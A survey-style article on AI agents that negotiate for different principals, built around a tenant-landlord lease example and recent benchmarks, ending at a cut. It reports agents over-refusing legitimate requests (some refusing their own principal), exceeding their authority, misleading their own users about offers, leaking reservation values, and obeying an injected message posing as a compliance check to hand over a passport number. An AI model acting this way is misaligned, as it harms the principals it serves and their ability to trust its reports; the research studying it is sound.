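# Communication between AI agents that represent different principals, and its alignment problems

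## How AI agents speak for different principals

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task for someone over many steps without asking permission for each. Most agents work on things like files, web pages and databases, but companies now also sell agents that talk to other people on the user's behalf, to book, complain or bargain. The business they call may answer with an agent too. This is agent-mediated communication. In its basic form, principal A briefs agent A, agent A talks to agent B, and agent B reports to principal B. The answer travels back along the same chain.

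The vocabulary comes from economics, where Stephen Ross wrote in 1973 that an agency relationship arises when one party acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" another in some domain of decisions. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) applies this definition to language models. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI agent that speaks and acts for one principal towards others is that principal's *representative*. Each side's *counterparty* is the other principal together with its representative.

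For example, a tenant and a landlord might have agreed on a flat and a rent, but not on the move-in date or the length of the lease. Each has an AI agent negotiate these two terms. The tenant wants to move in early and have a short lease. The landlord wants a later date, because he has repairs to finish, and a long lease. Each cares more about one term than the other, but neither knows which term matters more to the other party.

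### The chain, link by link

The tenant begins by telling her agent what she wants, what she will not accept and how she would like to come across. These instructions are the *brief*, and they are never complete. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to book flights to a conference. The agent may book flights that arrive just in time for the first session and leave after the last one. The next time, it may book a return flight on the morning of the final day because that flight is on sale. A more careful instruction would have prevented this, but the user has to think of it first. Dignum and Dignum add that other agents may act on the bad result, and the user may notice only many steps later. The tenant might likewise forget to mention that her current lease has some time left. Her agent, knowing only that she wants an early start date, could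 then negotiate one that leaves her paying rent on two homes at once.

The agent may also pursue aims that the tenant never gave it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that a model provider or an advertiser can shape what an agent pursues without the user being able to tell. They call such parties "shadow principals". Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, applies the phrase to developers and describes their influence on the agent as persistent and obscured, though incomplete.

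Then the two agents talk, usually with neither principal watching. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, sort what can go wrong there by the form it takes, and illustrate it with the sale of a used car. When the buyer asks for the seller's minimum, the agent may simply name it. It may keep the figure to itself and still fold when the buyer threatens to walk away. It may hold the price and remark that the seller "seems pretty motivated", which weakens her position without giving away a number. Or the conversation may be clean while a listing that the agent drafts puts the minimum in writing. (Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells an agent for telephone disputes, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. The taxonomy stands up without it.)

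Meaning can shift at this link even when no secret is revealed. Earlier multi-agent systems research gave agents formal languages, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, which specify whether a message is, for example, a request or a promise. Agents that run on language models mostly write to each other in ordinary prose. Dignum and Dignum imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor to the university and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should look up the time, if it has it, but it might instead ask the visitor and give the request as the reason. The same English sentence can ask for either action, whereas a formal language has a separate message type for each. In the tenancy example, "could she move in earlier?" may be an enquiry or an opening bid. If the landlord's agent takes it for a bid, it will ask for something in return, and it may already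 hold a *misreading*, a false belief about what the other principal values, will accept or intends.

Finally, the landlord's agent reports to the landlord, normally in a summary. On the shopping service that Google (2025) describes, the user answers a few questions about a product, Google phones nearby shops, and the user gets a summary by text or email. Any summary leaves something out. The tenant's agent wrote that she would prefer a short lease, but the landlord reads in his summary that she insists on one. He has little to check this against, although Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe that users generally assume their agent will report honestly. The problem also occurs within a single company. The cloud-data firm Eon runs an assistant made of many agents. In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, from August 2026, Eon's team names missing provenance as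 the biggest gap it met, because answers came back from another agent without enough of a trail for a second person to verify them.

The person at the end of the chain also has trouble telling where an error was introduced. Suppose the landlord reads a demand that he finds unreasonable. The tenant may really have made it, her agent may have added it to fill a gap in her instructions, or his own agent may have sharpened the wording in its report. He can't tell these cases apart, and the easiest conclusion is that the tenant is difficult. His annoyed reply then goes back to her through the same agents.

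### What a representative holds

Li and Shi use a simple formal model of the arrangement. The principal *P* gives the agent a private state, *S*ₚ, which contains facts, bounds and instructions. The agent then keeps one channel open with *P* and another with the counterparty *C*. *C* never sees *S*ₚ or the channel between *P* and the agent, but can probe, flatter or invent urgency to learn what they contain. After the briefing, *P* may still send follow-ups, ask for updates or change the instructions.

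The most sensitive item in the private state is the *reservation value*, the worst terms a principal would still accept. When there are two points to settle, it depends more on how the terms combine than on a separate limit for each. The tenant might accept a late date with a short lease but refuse the same date with a long one. An agent that knows only the latest date and the longest lease she would accept doesn't know which combinations within those limits she would refuse.

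Some private information is useful only if the agent shares it. The landlord's repairs explain why he wants a later date, so his agent may do well to mention them, but doing so also reveals to the tenant's agent that he cannot easily offer an earlier one. An agent that refuses to share any information leaks nothing, but it cannot rent out a flat. Li and Shi therefore count it as a failure when an agent declines legitimate requests, whether from its own principal or from the counterparty on topics that the principal has cleared.

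Authority is separate from information. A representative may be allowed only to ask questions, or to make proposals, or to commit its principal, and the counterparty cannot tell which because it never sees the representative's brief. When a tenant's agent sends the word "agreed", the landlord's agent may not know whether the tenant has agreed. A *mandate* states the representative's authority and its limits in a form that others can check, and developers have begun to build mandates that carry a cryptographic signature. In everyday dealings, the other side still mostly guesses. Under30CEO's *AI Phone Calls Go Mainstream as Meta Muse Dials Businesses* (2026) advises small firms to decide beforehand what a caller's agent may do, such as make a booking, and what still needs a person, such as a refund.

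The representative has discretion over whatever the brief and the authority leave open, such as which point to raise first, when to give way, how warmly to write, and when to stop and ask. An agent with no discretion could only carry messages, and the tenant would have to conduct the negotiation herself. If the agent has a lot of discretion, the result depends heavily on how well it guesses what she would have said.

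### Similar arrangements, and the name

The nearest established field is the study of AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines this as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. Its standard example is Gmail's smart reply, where a person picks a suggested answer, perhaps edits it, and sends it. That person reads all incoming messages and approves all replies, whereas the tenant and landlord need not see any of the messages in the chain between them. The difference is one of degree, since Hancock and colleagues list autonomy among the dimensions of their subject, compare it to the relation between principal and agent, and foresee systems that hold conversations with little input from the sender. Most of the tools they knew of, however, served only the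 sender.

Some of that field's findings may carry over to agents. Hancock and colleagues cite an early experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which people held their partner less responsible for a conversation that went badly when smart replies had been in use. The partner in that experiment still chose what to send, so it is unclear whether people would be as forgiving when an agent conducts the whole exchange.

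Many agents can also work for one principal. Eon's assistant has a root agent that passes each question to one of about twenty specialists in the same service, or to one of a few that run elsewhere. If two specialists worked against each other, Eon could rewrite the instructions of either. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, describes two people, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents edit the same repository, one for security and the other for code quality. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither person has authority over the other's agent. The agents may overwrite each other's work, or produce a merged version that looks plausible but contradicts itself. Alice and Bob both want the program to work, so they have more common ground than a tenant and a landlord have on the length of a lease.

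A neutral mediator is a single agent that serves both sides. A letting platform could run one that hears the tenant and the landlord in confidence and proposes a date and a term. It would know both sides' private information, which an agent representing only one side would not, and it could not argue for one party without wronging the other. Li and Shi do not sharply distinguish mediators from representatives. They list an agent that mediates between two employees alongside agents that negotiate with a vendor, although a mediator owes loyalty to both sides and a representative owes it to one.

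The chain has no settled name. ATR, a Japanese research institute, used "agent-mediated communication" in 2001 to mean nearly the reverse. Its personal agent used a record of a conference visitor's activities to get people talking face to face. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) uses "agent communication" for any exchange that involves at least one agent and takes place during a user's task, including an agent's call to a software tool.

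### How far such agents are in use

Telephone agents for consumers spread quickly in the second half of 2026. In April, Google's help page for businesses listed automated calls that book appointments, check restaurant waiting times and confirm prices and stock, but only in the United States and not in five of its states. *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that in September Pixel 11 owners could test calls by Google's assistant Gemini. Elon Musk announced a similar function for Grok Bot on 25 October (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*). Meta opened calling to all paying American users of its agent Muse on 12 November, according to Under30CEO, though Muse has not officially launched in Britain (Loosemore, 2026, *AI Agents Hit The Phones*). On 17 November, Google announced a free release of Gemini's calling feature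 in six countries (Rosenberg, 2026, *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*).

None of these accounts gives the number of calls agents make. Meta's figure of more than ten million Muse users includes people who have never asked it to call anyone. A shop assistant, rather than another AI agent, also often answers these calls, but businesses are starting to use agents too. Hale (2026), in *Zoom will let you add a fully AI receptionist at work*, reported in July that Zoom had made its AI receptionist available to firms with any telephone provider. A customer's agent can therefore already end up talking to a business's agent without anyone having planned it.

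Software has a more orderly route in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of shared software projects, that June. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, sets out how an exchange runs:

1. The agent that wants something, the client, fetches the other agent's "Agent Card", by default from a standard web address.
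2. The card tells the client who provides the remote agent, what skills it offers and how to authenticate.
3. The client authenticates and sends a message of text, files or structured data.
4. The remote agent answers directly or opens a task, which moves through fixed states such as "working" and "completed". Two of the states pause the task until the client supplies more information or credentials, which leaves room for a negotiation or an approval.
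5. The results come back as documents or data.

The client sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. The landlord's agent could publish a card offering to discuss a lease, and the tenant's agent could respond by opening a task.

Writers disagree on whether A2A suits agents with different principals. According to *MPAC*, the protocol assumes that one principal owns and trusts every agent. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of such protocols, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) both present it as a standard for work across organisations. Agents from different organisations can connect, so *MPAC* overstates the limit. Rijo describes how a publisher's selling agent can advertise that it answers deal proposals, and how an advertising agency's buying agent can take up the offer. But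 the protocol's two roles are a party that wants work done and a party that does it, and it lacks features that strangers need. Eon's team found no standard place in a message to identify who is asking, and its workaround worked only because the team controlled both ends. Version 1.0, which the Agentic AI Foundation dates to March 2026, added signed cards that let a client verify an agent's identity, but these don't show what the agent's principal has authorised it to accept.

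A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations support the protocol and that it is used in production in supply chains and financial services. But a company can support A2A without using it to communicate with other companies' agents. Eon's production system, for example, uses A2A largely among the firm's own agents. TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* describes a consultancy, Emerton Data, that relies heavily on the companion standard for connecting agents to tools and data but so far makes little use of A2A. Governments are nonetheless preparing for wider use. Australia's industry department commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which analyses agents that operate across organisational boundaries. Agents representing different people have bargained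 with each other mainly in experiments such as Project Deal, a marketplace that Anthropic ran among its employees.

### Two kinds of alignment

People who delegate in this way need two things from the agents. *Agent-to-principal alignment* is how far a representative pursues what its own principal wants. The tenant's agent, for example, should follow the tenant's priorities and stay within her limits. *Agent-to-agent alignment* is how far the aims, mutual understanding and norms of different principals' representatives let them reach outcomes that are good for those principals. The agents don't have to want the same thing. The tenant's agent and the landlord's agent want different dates and terms, but they can still find a lease on which each principal concedes what matters less to them. Theorists separate the two properties in *delegation games*, formal models in which agents choose the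 actions and the outcomes affect their principals. Two loyal agents can still lack agent-to-agent alignment, because each can hide what its principal cares about, misjudge the other side and hold out until the tenant and landlord have a worse lease than they would have reached by talking to each other, or no lease at all.

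## Whether an agent stands for its own principal

A tenant's agent can fail her in two ways. It may not know what she wants, for instance because it believes that the move-in date matters most to her when she cares far more about the length of the lease. Or it may know this and still give way on the length when the landlord's agent presses. Agent-to-principal alignment therefore has two parts. *Knowledge* is how well the agent understands what the principal wants. *Loyalty* is how firmly it holds to those wishes when another party wants something else. (The theory of delegation games does not separate the two, and measures only how far the agent's preferences differ from the principal's.)

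The tenant usually can't tell whether her agent lacked knowledge or loyalty, because either way she ends up with a twelve-month lease she did not want. If it lacked knowledge, she can tell it more next time, but if it lacked loyalty, telling it more won't help and could make matters worse, since the agent would have more to give away.

### Why briefs are incomplete

Even a careful principal leaves things out of the brief. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's preferences are often implicit, that they change as a task goes on, and that people often don't know what they want until they see the system act. The tenant, for example, does not tell her agent to avoid sounding desperate, because any friend would know that. Halfway through the talks she hears that her employer may move her to another city, so a short lease is now worth more to her. Then the agent suggests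 a twelve-month lease with a break clause after six, and she realises that she wanted a short lease only so that she would be free to leave.

Long and colleagues therefore let the principal add to the brief while the agent works. Their system invites speakers to a university seminar by email. The organiser starts with a few rules in plain English, such as to stop writing to someone after three unanswered emails. The agent proposes each step along with the rule behind it, and the organiser approves or corrects it. When no rule covers a reply, the agent stops and asks the organiser. In their example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom, the organiser says Zoom is allowed, and the system saves that answer as a new rule.

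This works only if the agent notices when its instructions don't cover a situation. In a test on 100 scenarios, the model correctly judged whether a message needed the organiser's attention 93% of the time when it could see the existing rules and some examples. Without the examples, it was correct 79% of the time. Agents that guess instead of asking do less well than people might hope. In Anthropic's Project Swap, where agents traded on employees' behalf, the match with people's preferences was 61%.

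Ten people tried DoubleAgents over two days with simulated speakers. Their comfort with letting it send emails unsupervised rose from about 3 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, but hardly changed for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that the rules don't usually cover these emails. The sample is tiny, all the participants used AI tools every day, and their comfort doesn't show that the agent was accurate. Still, they were least willing to delegate when their instructions didn't cover the situation, which happens often in a negotiation.

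### LaCroix's argument that alignment needs language

If an agent mostly fails because it doesn't know enough, the channel between principal and agent matters a great deal. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, concludes from this that robust value alignment is impossible without language. By "robust" he means close enough to perfect for the stakes at hand. His main argument has seven steps:

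1. Principal-agent problems are chiefly problems of unequal information.
2. The value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's objectives match people's values, has the same structure as a principal-agent problem.
3. So value alignment is chiefly a problem of unequal information.
4. Solving a problem of unequal information takes some capacity to transfer information, and a more complex problem takes a richer capacity.
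5. So robust value alignment in complex cases takes a rich capacity to transfer information.
6. Language is a uniquely robust capacity of this kind.
7. So robust value alignment in complex cases needs language.

LaCroix concludes only that language is necessary for value alignment, and grants that people who share a language often fail to align their values. Steps 3, 5 and 7 follow from the others, so the argument rests on four premises.

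LaCroix argues that principal-agent problems arise mainly from unequal information. If neither side has private information and they want the same thing, there is no problem. If neither has private information but they want different things, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what she would have done herself, a contract theory result he takes from Laffont and Martimort. Once information is unequal, things can go wrong even between parties who agree on everything. In LaCroix's example, a principal picks a number, an agent has to guess it, and both are rewarded only if the guess is right. They want the same outcome, but the agent can still guess wrong. LaCroix concludes that a conflict of values is neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem.

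A counterexample is an agent that knows its principal's wishes but serves someone else. Suppose that the tenant's agent knows exactly what she wants, but a letting platform supplies the agent and earns more from long leases. The agent steers her towards a twelve-month lease. LaCroix could answer that the tenant lacks information about the agent, and that she could penalise it if she saw what it was doing. But a penalty only works on an agent that has something to lose. An estate agent can lose a commission, but a language model earns none, and the tenant cannot retrain it. LaCroix accepts part of this, writing that a contract must also carry adequate incentives or penalties and that information alone cannot cause action.

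LaCroix's later paper, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), argues that misaligned objectives can cause the problem on their own when the agent is an AI system, even though they cannot in the economic model. His reason is that nobody can specify an AI system's objective completely and correctly. This undercuts the step from economics to AI in his earlier argument. Unequal information is then one source of misalignment among several, and he would need a new reason to call it the main one.

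LaCroix argues that value alignment has the same structure as the problem of getting a human agent to serve a principal, because in both cases one party delegates a task to another. He adds that the solutions may differ, since a human agent already has language and values. A critic can object that "aligning AI with human values" has no identifiable principal, whereas a shopkeeper's principal is the customer. The objection has some force against the general claim but little in the case of an AI representative for a tenant, where one person has hired one agent for one job.

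LaCroix argues that solving principal-agent problems takes a transfer of information. But homeowners who can't listen to their estate agent's phone calls can still give the agent a reason to work hard by paying a commission that rises with the sale price. Economists count this as a solution to hidden action, meaning things an agent does that the principal cannot observe, even though the homeowners still don't know what was said. LaCroix replies that an agent has to understand a reward before the reward can change its objectives. He says food or a shock may be enough to teach a simple objective, but not a complicated one.

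The tenant uses language to tell her agent what she wants, but she also needs to know what the agent has done, and an agent that can report in fluent English can also report falsely. This does not contradict LaCroix's conclusion, because he never says that language is enough, but it limits what the tenant gains from a better way to brief her agent.

The defence of the claim that language is uniquely robust is *compositionality*. The meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, so a limited vocabulary yields an unlimited number of messages. For example, the tenant can write that she would take the later date, but only with a break clause after six months. With only one signal for "early" and one for "short", she could not express that condition.

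A system can also learn what someone wants from their behaviour instead of from language. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes what the person does and infers which objective would explain it. LaCroix objects that many different objectives fit the same behaviour, that the method wrongly assumes people act optimally, and that it is too slow when the stakes are high. This seems right for the tenant, whose last two leases ran for six months, perhaps because she likes short leases or perhaps because nobody offered her a longer one.

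A formal notation is a stronger alternative to English. A table that scores every combination of date and length would specify what the tenant will accept more exactly than a paragraph of English could. LaCroix says that only some features of natural language matter, chiefly the compositional ones. Formal languages are compositional too, so his argument seems to support any compositional system. English still has one advantage, which is that the tenant can mention a break clause even if nobody thought to add a column for it to the table.

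Whether today's AI agents satisfy the condition depends on what counts as having language. LaCroix, writing when GPT-3 was a leading model, denied that such systems were truly linguistic and preferred to call them "large corpus models" or "stochastic parrots". If that is also true of current models, nobody can robustly align an agent built on them. If current models do have language, agents built on them meet a necessary condition for robust alignment, but the argument doesn't show whether they will stay loyal.

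### Pressure from the other side

Li and Shi turned their list of failures into a test called PrincipalBench, in which a second language model plays the counterparty and presses the agent over several turns. They ran 13 models on a core set of 36 situations under three conditions: no instructions about loyalty, seven loyalty rules, and the same rules plus a label on each message showing whether it comes from the principal. They repeated the resulting 108 trials per model five times. A program searched the transcripts for withheld facts, and language models judged whether the agent had done harm, which includes refusing a legitimate request.

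Nine models, including Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.1, did harm in at most 19.5% of trials. The rate was 46% for GLM-4.6, 53.6% for GPT-5-mini, 71.1% for GPT-5 and 75.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. The three worst models did harm mostly by refusing legitimate requests, which happened in 67% of trials, while they leaked a secret in only 3%. Such an agent would keep the tenant's reservation value secret but also refuse to summarise her own notes for her. The nine better models refused in 14% of trials and leaked in 12%. On 24 situations that the researchers wrote later, those nine refused less often, in 9% of trials, and leaked more often, in 18%.

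The seven rules are sensible advice for any negotiator. They include treating the counterparty's credentials and deadlines as tactics, declining without naming what is withheld (since "I can't share her medical history" reveals that there is one), never making an offer exactly at the principal's limit, and holding a conditional concession in reserve. In a single run, the rules cut harm by Qwen3-32B from 25% to 12% but raised it for GPT-5-mini from 44% to 76%, because GPT-5-mini already refused too much and the rules made it refuse more. The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the adversary. In 12 trials designed to provoke this error, the agent refused its principal 9 times, and adding the label that marks the speaker reduced this to 3.

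Li and Shi also trained small models to imitate a larger one that had the rules in its prompt. Each of their five attempts reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other, and they suspect a structural limit. These failures, several of them on models of eight billion parameters, show that the problem is hard, but not that it is insoluble. Li and Shi did not test the same models on ordinary requests with no counterparty, so some of the refusals may come from general caution.

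*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a leak can cost the principal money, unlike in PrincipalBench. Its 1,764 scenarios present 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and dealings with landlords, under seven tactics each. Fixed programs play both the counterparty and the principal. If the agent states its principal's reservation value, the counterparty offers exactly that value and never improves on it. The agent may accept a good offer by itself, must ask the principal about a middling one, and must refuse anything below the reservation value. In 30% of situations the principal raises that value partway through, and in 10% of scenarios no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away. Liu counts a run as a *faithful success* if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking its limits, exceeding its authority or revealing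 confidential information.

Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios. Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, with Gemma-4-26B-A4B scoring highest. A simple rule-based agent reached 92% and disclosed nothing. Liu wrote that agent with some knowledge of how the scenarios were generated, so the comparison favors it. Still, its score suggests that the trade-off between leaking and refusing comes from how the models behave rather than from the task itself.

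The models closed 13,755 deals, and in 48% of them the agent had breached at least one duty. Many of the principals would never have noticed, since 29% of those deals were still better than the principal's minimum. Agents were much better at observing a limit than at keeping it secret. They settled below the reservation value in 1% to 26% of runs, depending on the model, but disclosed that value to the other side in 2% to 80%. Disclosing it can sound firm, as in one run where the agent told a broadband company that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and the deal closed at $145. A tenant's agent makes the same mistake when it tells the other side that she will go no higher than nine months.

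To measure how much disclosure hurts the principal, Liu edited the first message from each of two models to include a sentence revealing the reservation value. Surplus, which is 0 for a deal at the reservation value and 1 for the best deal available to a faithful agent, fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. These figures cover only cases where the agent closed a deal both with and without the added sentence and had not revealed the value on its own. This is close to a worst case, because the scripted counterparty exploits every disclosure, while Liu notes that today's language models often fail to use a limit they have learned.

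False deadlines and invented legal caps made no significant difference, but an instruction planted in the counterparty's message cut faithful success by 12 percentage points. Agents obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. One such message posed as an automated compliance check and asked for the customer's passport number and home address. Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Nobody had argued with the agent, so it seems to have misjudged who was entitled to give it orders rather than given in to pressure. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an exploratory study of autonomous agents, reports that agents also complied with people who were not their owners in settings other than bargaining.

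Agents also lost track of their principal's orders. Of the deals they closed after the principal had raised the reservation value, 13% met the old value but not the new one. The tenant who learns during the negotiation that she may have to move could tell her agent immediately and still get a lease that she would have accepted only before she learned this.

Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties in the prompt had no measurable effect. The rules from PrincipalBench reduced breaches, but the agent closed deals in 26% of runs instead of 59%, and faithful success fell by 7 points. Code that checked every binding step stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not stop disclosures because it did not read the messages. All 17 models ran with little or no extended reasoning, and none had more than 120 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial systems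 may do better.

### When the principal joins in

In PrincipalBench the principal falls silent once the negotiation begins, and in SovereignNegotiation-Bench the principal mostly answers requests for approval. Real principals interfere more. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same negotiations with and without a user whom the agent could consult. It ran each pairing of seven bargaining games and eight models 100 times in each condition, for a total of 11,200 runs. The user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, talked to the agent in private and saw nothing of the exchange with the other side, but no deal was final without the user's consent.

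Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gain was 35.8% when a buyer and a seller haggled over one price, but there was no gain in the two games where players divide several kinds of goods that each values differently. In the game most like the lease, where players negotiate the hourly rate and length of a contract, the gain was 19.2%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Agents with a user conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for those without.

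Agents also misrepresented their users. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of runs with a user, compared with 2.92% of runs without one. In one run, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Inaccurate statements and similar misconduct towards the counterparty rose from 2.6% to 5.5% of runs.

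Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of runs, usually by misreporting the negotiation. One agent pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in 50% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. None of this misconduct had a measurable link with the payout, so a user who looks only at the deal won't detect it.

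It is less clear that the user's presence is the cause. An agent can't mislead a user who isn't there, so the 14.3% rate has no baseline. The two conditions also differ in other ways. Without a user, the agent reads the preferences in its instructions, whereas with a user it has to ask for them. The user can also veto a deal and give advice, so some of the extra payout may come from GPT-5.6 Terra's good judgement. Pan and colleagues partly separated these effects by testing a user who only gave answers like "I'll leave it to you". The extra payout disappeared, but agents still misled this user in 8.6% of runs. For the tenant, a good conversation with her agent before the talks may lead to better terms, but she can't rely on what it tells her afterwards.

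### Other masters

An agent can also come under pressure from the parties that built it, host it or pay for it, the shadow principals that Stocker and Lehr and Lee describe. LaCroix treats them as a separate source of misalignment. He argues that a system may pursue its objective well and openly and still be misaligned for one person because it serves another's goals at her expense. On this view, asking whether the tenant's agent is aligned makes sense only if we say for whom.

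The developer has the most influence, because it decides what the model learns. Li and Shi point to Anthropic's finding that practice in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which was part of Claude Opus 4.7's training, had inadvertently contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic removed this practice for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier for scammers to fool and worse at negotiating good deals. People who used the model as a representative had not asked for either change. Anthropic made the decision for them, though it may well have been the right one, since a tenant has no claim to an agent that lies for her.

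A platform usually benefits from closing the deal. LaCroix mentions a human example, an estate agent who would rather sell quickly than wait for the best price. Suppose a letting site gives tenants a free agent and charges landlords for every signed lease. The site's interests match a tenant's except when the tenant ought to walk away. If the site judges its agent by the number of leases signed, many of the deals that Liu counts as breaches will count as successes.

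An advertiser can get what it wants without the agent ever breaking an instruction. The tenant's brief doesn't specify which removal firm to suggest, or which of two equally good flats to pursue first, so an advertiser's payment can decide these choices. She would have trouble finding out, because a slight bias in which flats the agent mentions first would show only across many tenants, whereas the transcript would show if it had revealed her limit. The loyalty tests PrincipalBench and SovereignNegotiation-Bench don't cover this, since the hostile party in them is always the counterparty, never a developer or advertiser with instructions of its own. Their scores are therefore little evidence of how an agent behaves when the company that runs it wants something the user does not.

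### What an agent owes in law

People have hired agents for centuries, and the law has detailed rules about what such agents owe. Liu takes them from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. The tenant's agent would owe her:

- *loyalty*, so it acts for her benefit and not for the landlord's or its own;
- *obedience*, so it commits her only within the authority she has given;
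- *confidentiality*, so it does not pass on her limit or her reasons for moving;
- *disclosure*, or candour, so it tells her truthfully what the landlord has offered, and also that the landlord's platform is paying it, if that is the case;
- *diligence*, so it pursues the remedies open to her.

On the evidence so far, AI agents do not meet this standard. Besides the leaks and the deals below the limit, the models in Liu's test exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of runs by accepting an offer they should have asked about or sharing a document without consent. In 27% of runs, gpt-oss-20b asked its principal to approve an amount the other side had never offered. When a company stonewalled, agents escalated the complaint only 56% of the time, although that option was always open. And an agent can't disclose a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, such as a preference its developer trained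 into it.

The law of agency deals with persons, who can agree to act for someone, be sued and forfeit their fee, but a language model can do none of these things. If the tenant's agent reveals her limit, she can't recover the loss from the agent, and she may not know whether to blame the company that trained the model, the company that sold her the service, or her own instructions.

Some of the measured breaches are less serious than they look. A human negotiator may help a client by deliberately stating the client's limit to end a stalemate. Liu counts every such statement as a breach, so the 48% figure reflects a stricter rule than many principals would set.

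Developers can also fix part of the problem. The duty to stay within one's authority is the easiest to enforce, because ordinary code can check each binding step before it happens, as it did in Liu's experiment. A signed mandate would let the landlord's side check too. Confidentiality is harder to enforce because a filter would have to detect what each message gives away. Training has helped less so far. When Li and Shi trained a small model to imitate a more loyal one, harmful trials fell from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 according to one judge, but there was almost no change according to a second.

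The law could place the duties on a person or company instead of on the software. Liu cites several scholars, including Benthall and Shekman in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for the view that AI agents should be designed as fiduciaries, which put the principal's interests first. Inyoung Cheong has drawn up a handbook of loyalty rules from the Restatements and tested whether a language model can spot violations. If the company that supplies the tenant's agent owed her these duties, it would have to tell her who else pays it, and she could sue it for a breach.

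## Whether agents of different principals can work together

Suppose the tenant cares most about a short lease and the landlord about a late start. Both would do better with a short lease that starts late than with a compromise on both length and start date, but their agents could be loyal and still not know that such a lease exists.

In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers on multi-agent systems call agents "aligned" when their objectives match, whereas AI safety researchers call a system aligned when it follows human intentions and values. In their example, agents of a charity, two governments and a logistics firm organise medical aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the firm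 wants to keep its costs down. Agents that follow their own principals' intentions can therefore still have conflicting objectives.

### Four things that agent-to-agent alignment can mean

Two representatives might have any of the following:

- *similar aims*, so they want the same outcomes or nearly the same;
- *correct beliefs about each other*, so each knows what the other side values and will accept;
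- *shared norms of conduct*, such as a rule that an offer stands for a day;
- *the ability to reach joint gains*, so they find outcomes that are better for both principals even though their aims differ.

Each of these can hold without the other three. For example, the tenant and the landlord have similar aims if both would like a nine-month lease best, but each agent may think the other side wants twelve months. The tenant's agent offers twelve to be agreeable, and the landlord's agent accepts for the same reason, so they settle on a lease that neither principal wanted. Neither agent follows a norm that would have exposed the mistake, such as stating its principal's first choice before conceding.

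Agents can also fail to reach a deal when they understand each other's goals correctly. Suppose the lease has ended and the two sides are disputing the deposit, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Each agent knows exactly what the other wants, and both know that settling would save the cost of a tribunal. But each has already withdrawn several offers, so neither trusts the other's next offer, and they go to the tribunal.

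A shared norm may not suit the agents that follow it. If both agents kept their priorities private and met halfway on every open term, they would agree on a middling date and a middling length and miss the late, short lease. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents sometimes reached consensus on a word that the agents had disfavoured before they interacted.

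Agents can reach a deal that benefits both principals without much agreement or understanding. For example, a tenant's agent can list three leases that the tenant likes equally, and the landlord's agent can pick the one with a late start because the landlord prefers it. The principals still want different things, and the tenant's agent may have wrongly expected the landlord's agent to pick the longest lease. The agents need no norms of their own if a court will enforce the signed contract.

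The principals need the joint gains, and the other three matter because they often make joint gains easier to reach. Carichon and colleagues set a stricter standard, "holistic alignment", which requires an agent's objectives to align with those of the other agents, and the agents to respect everyone's preferences and humanity's well-being. Requiring matching objectives seems wrong for a negotiation, since a tenant's agent that wanted what the landlord wants would be disloyal. But the concern for everyone else is fair. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes account of everybody the system affects. Two loyal agents that work well together could agree that the landlord's builders will work through the night before the tenant moves in, which would keep the neighbours awake.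 Economists use the word "collusion" for cooperation that harms outsiders.

### One set of actions, two games

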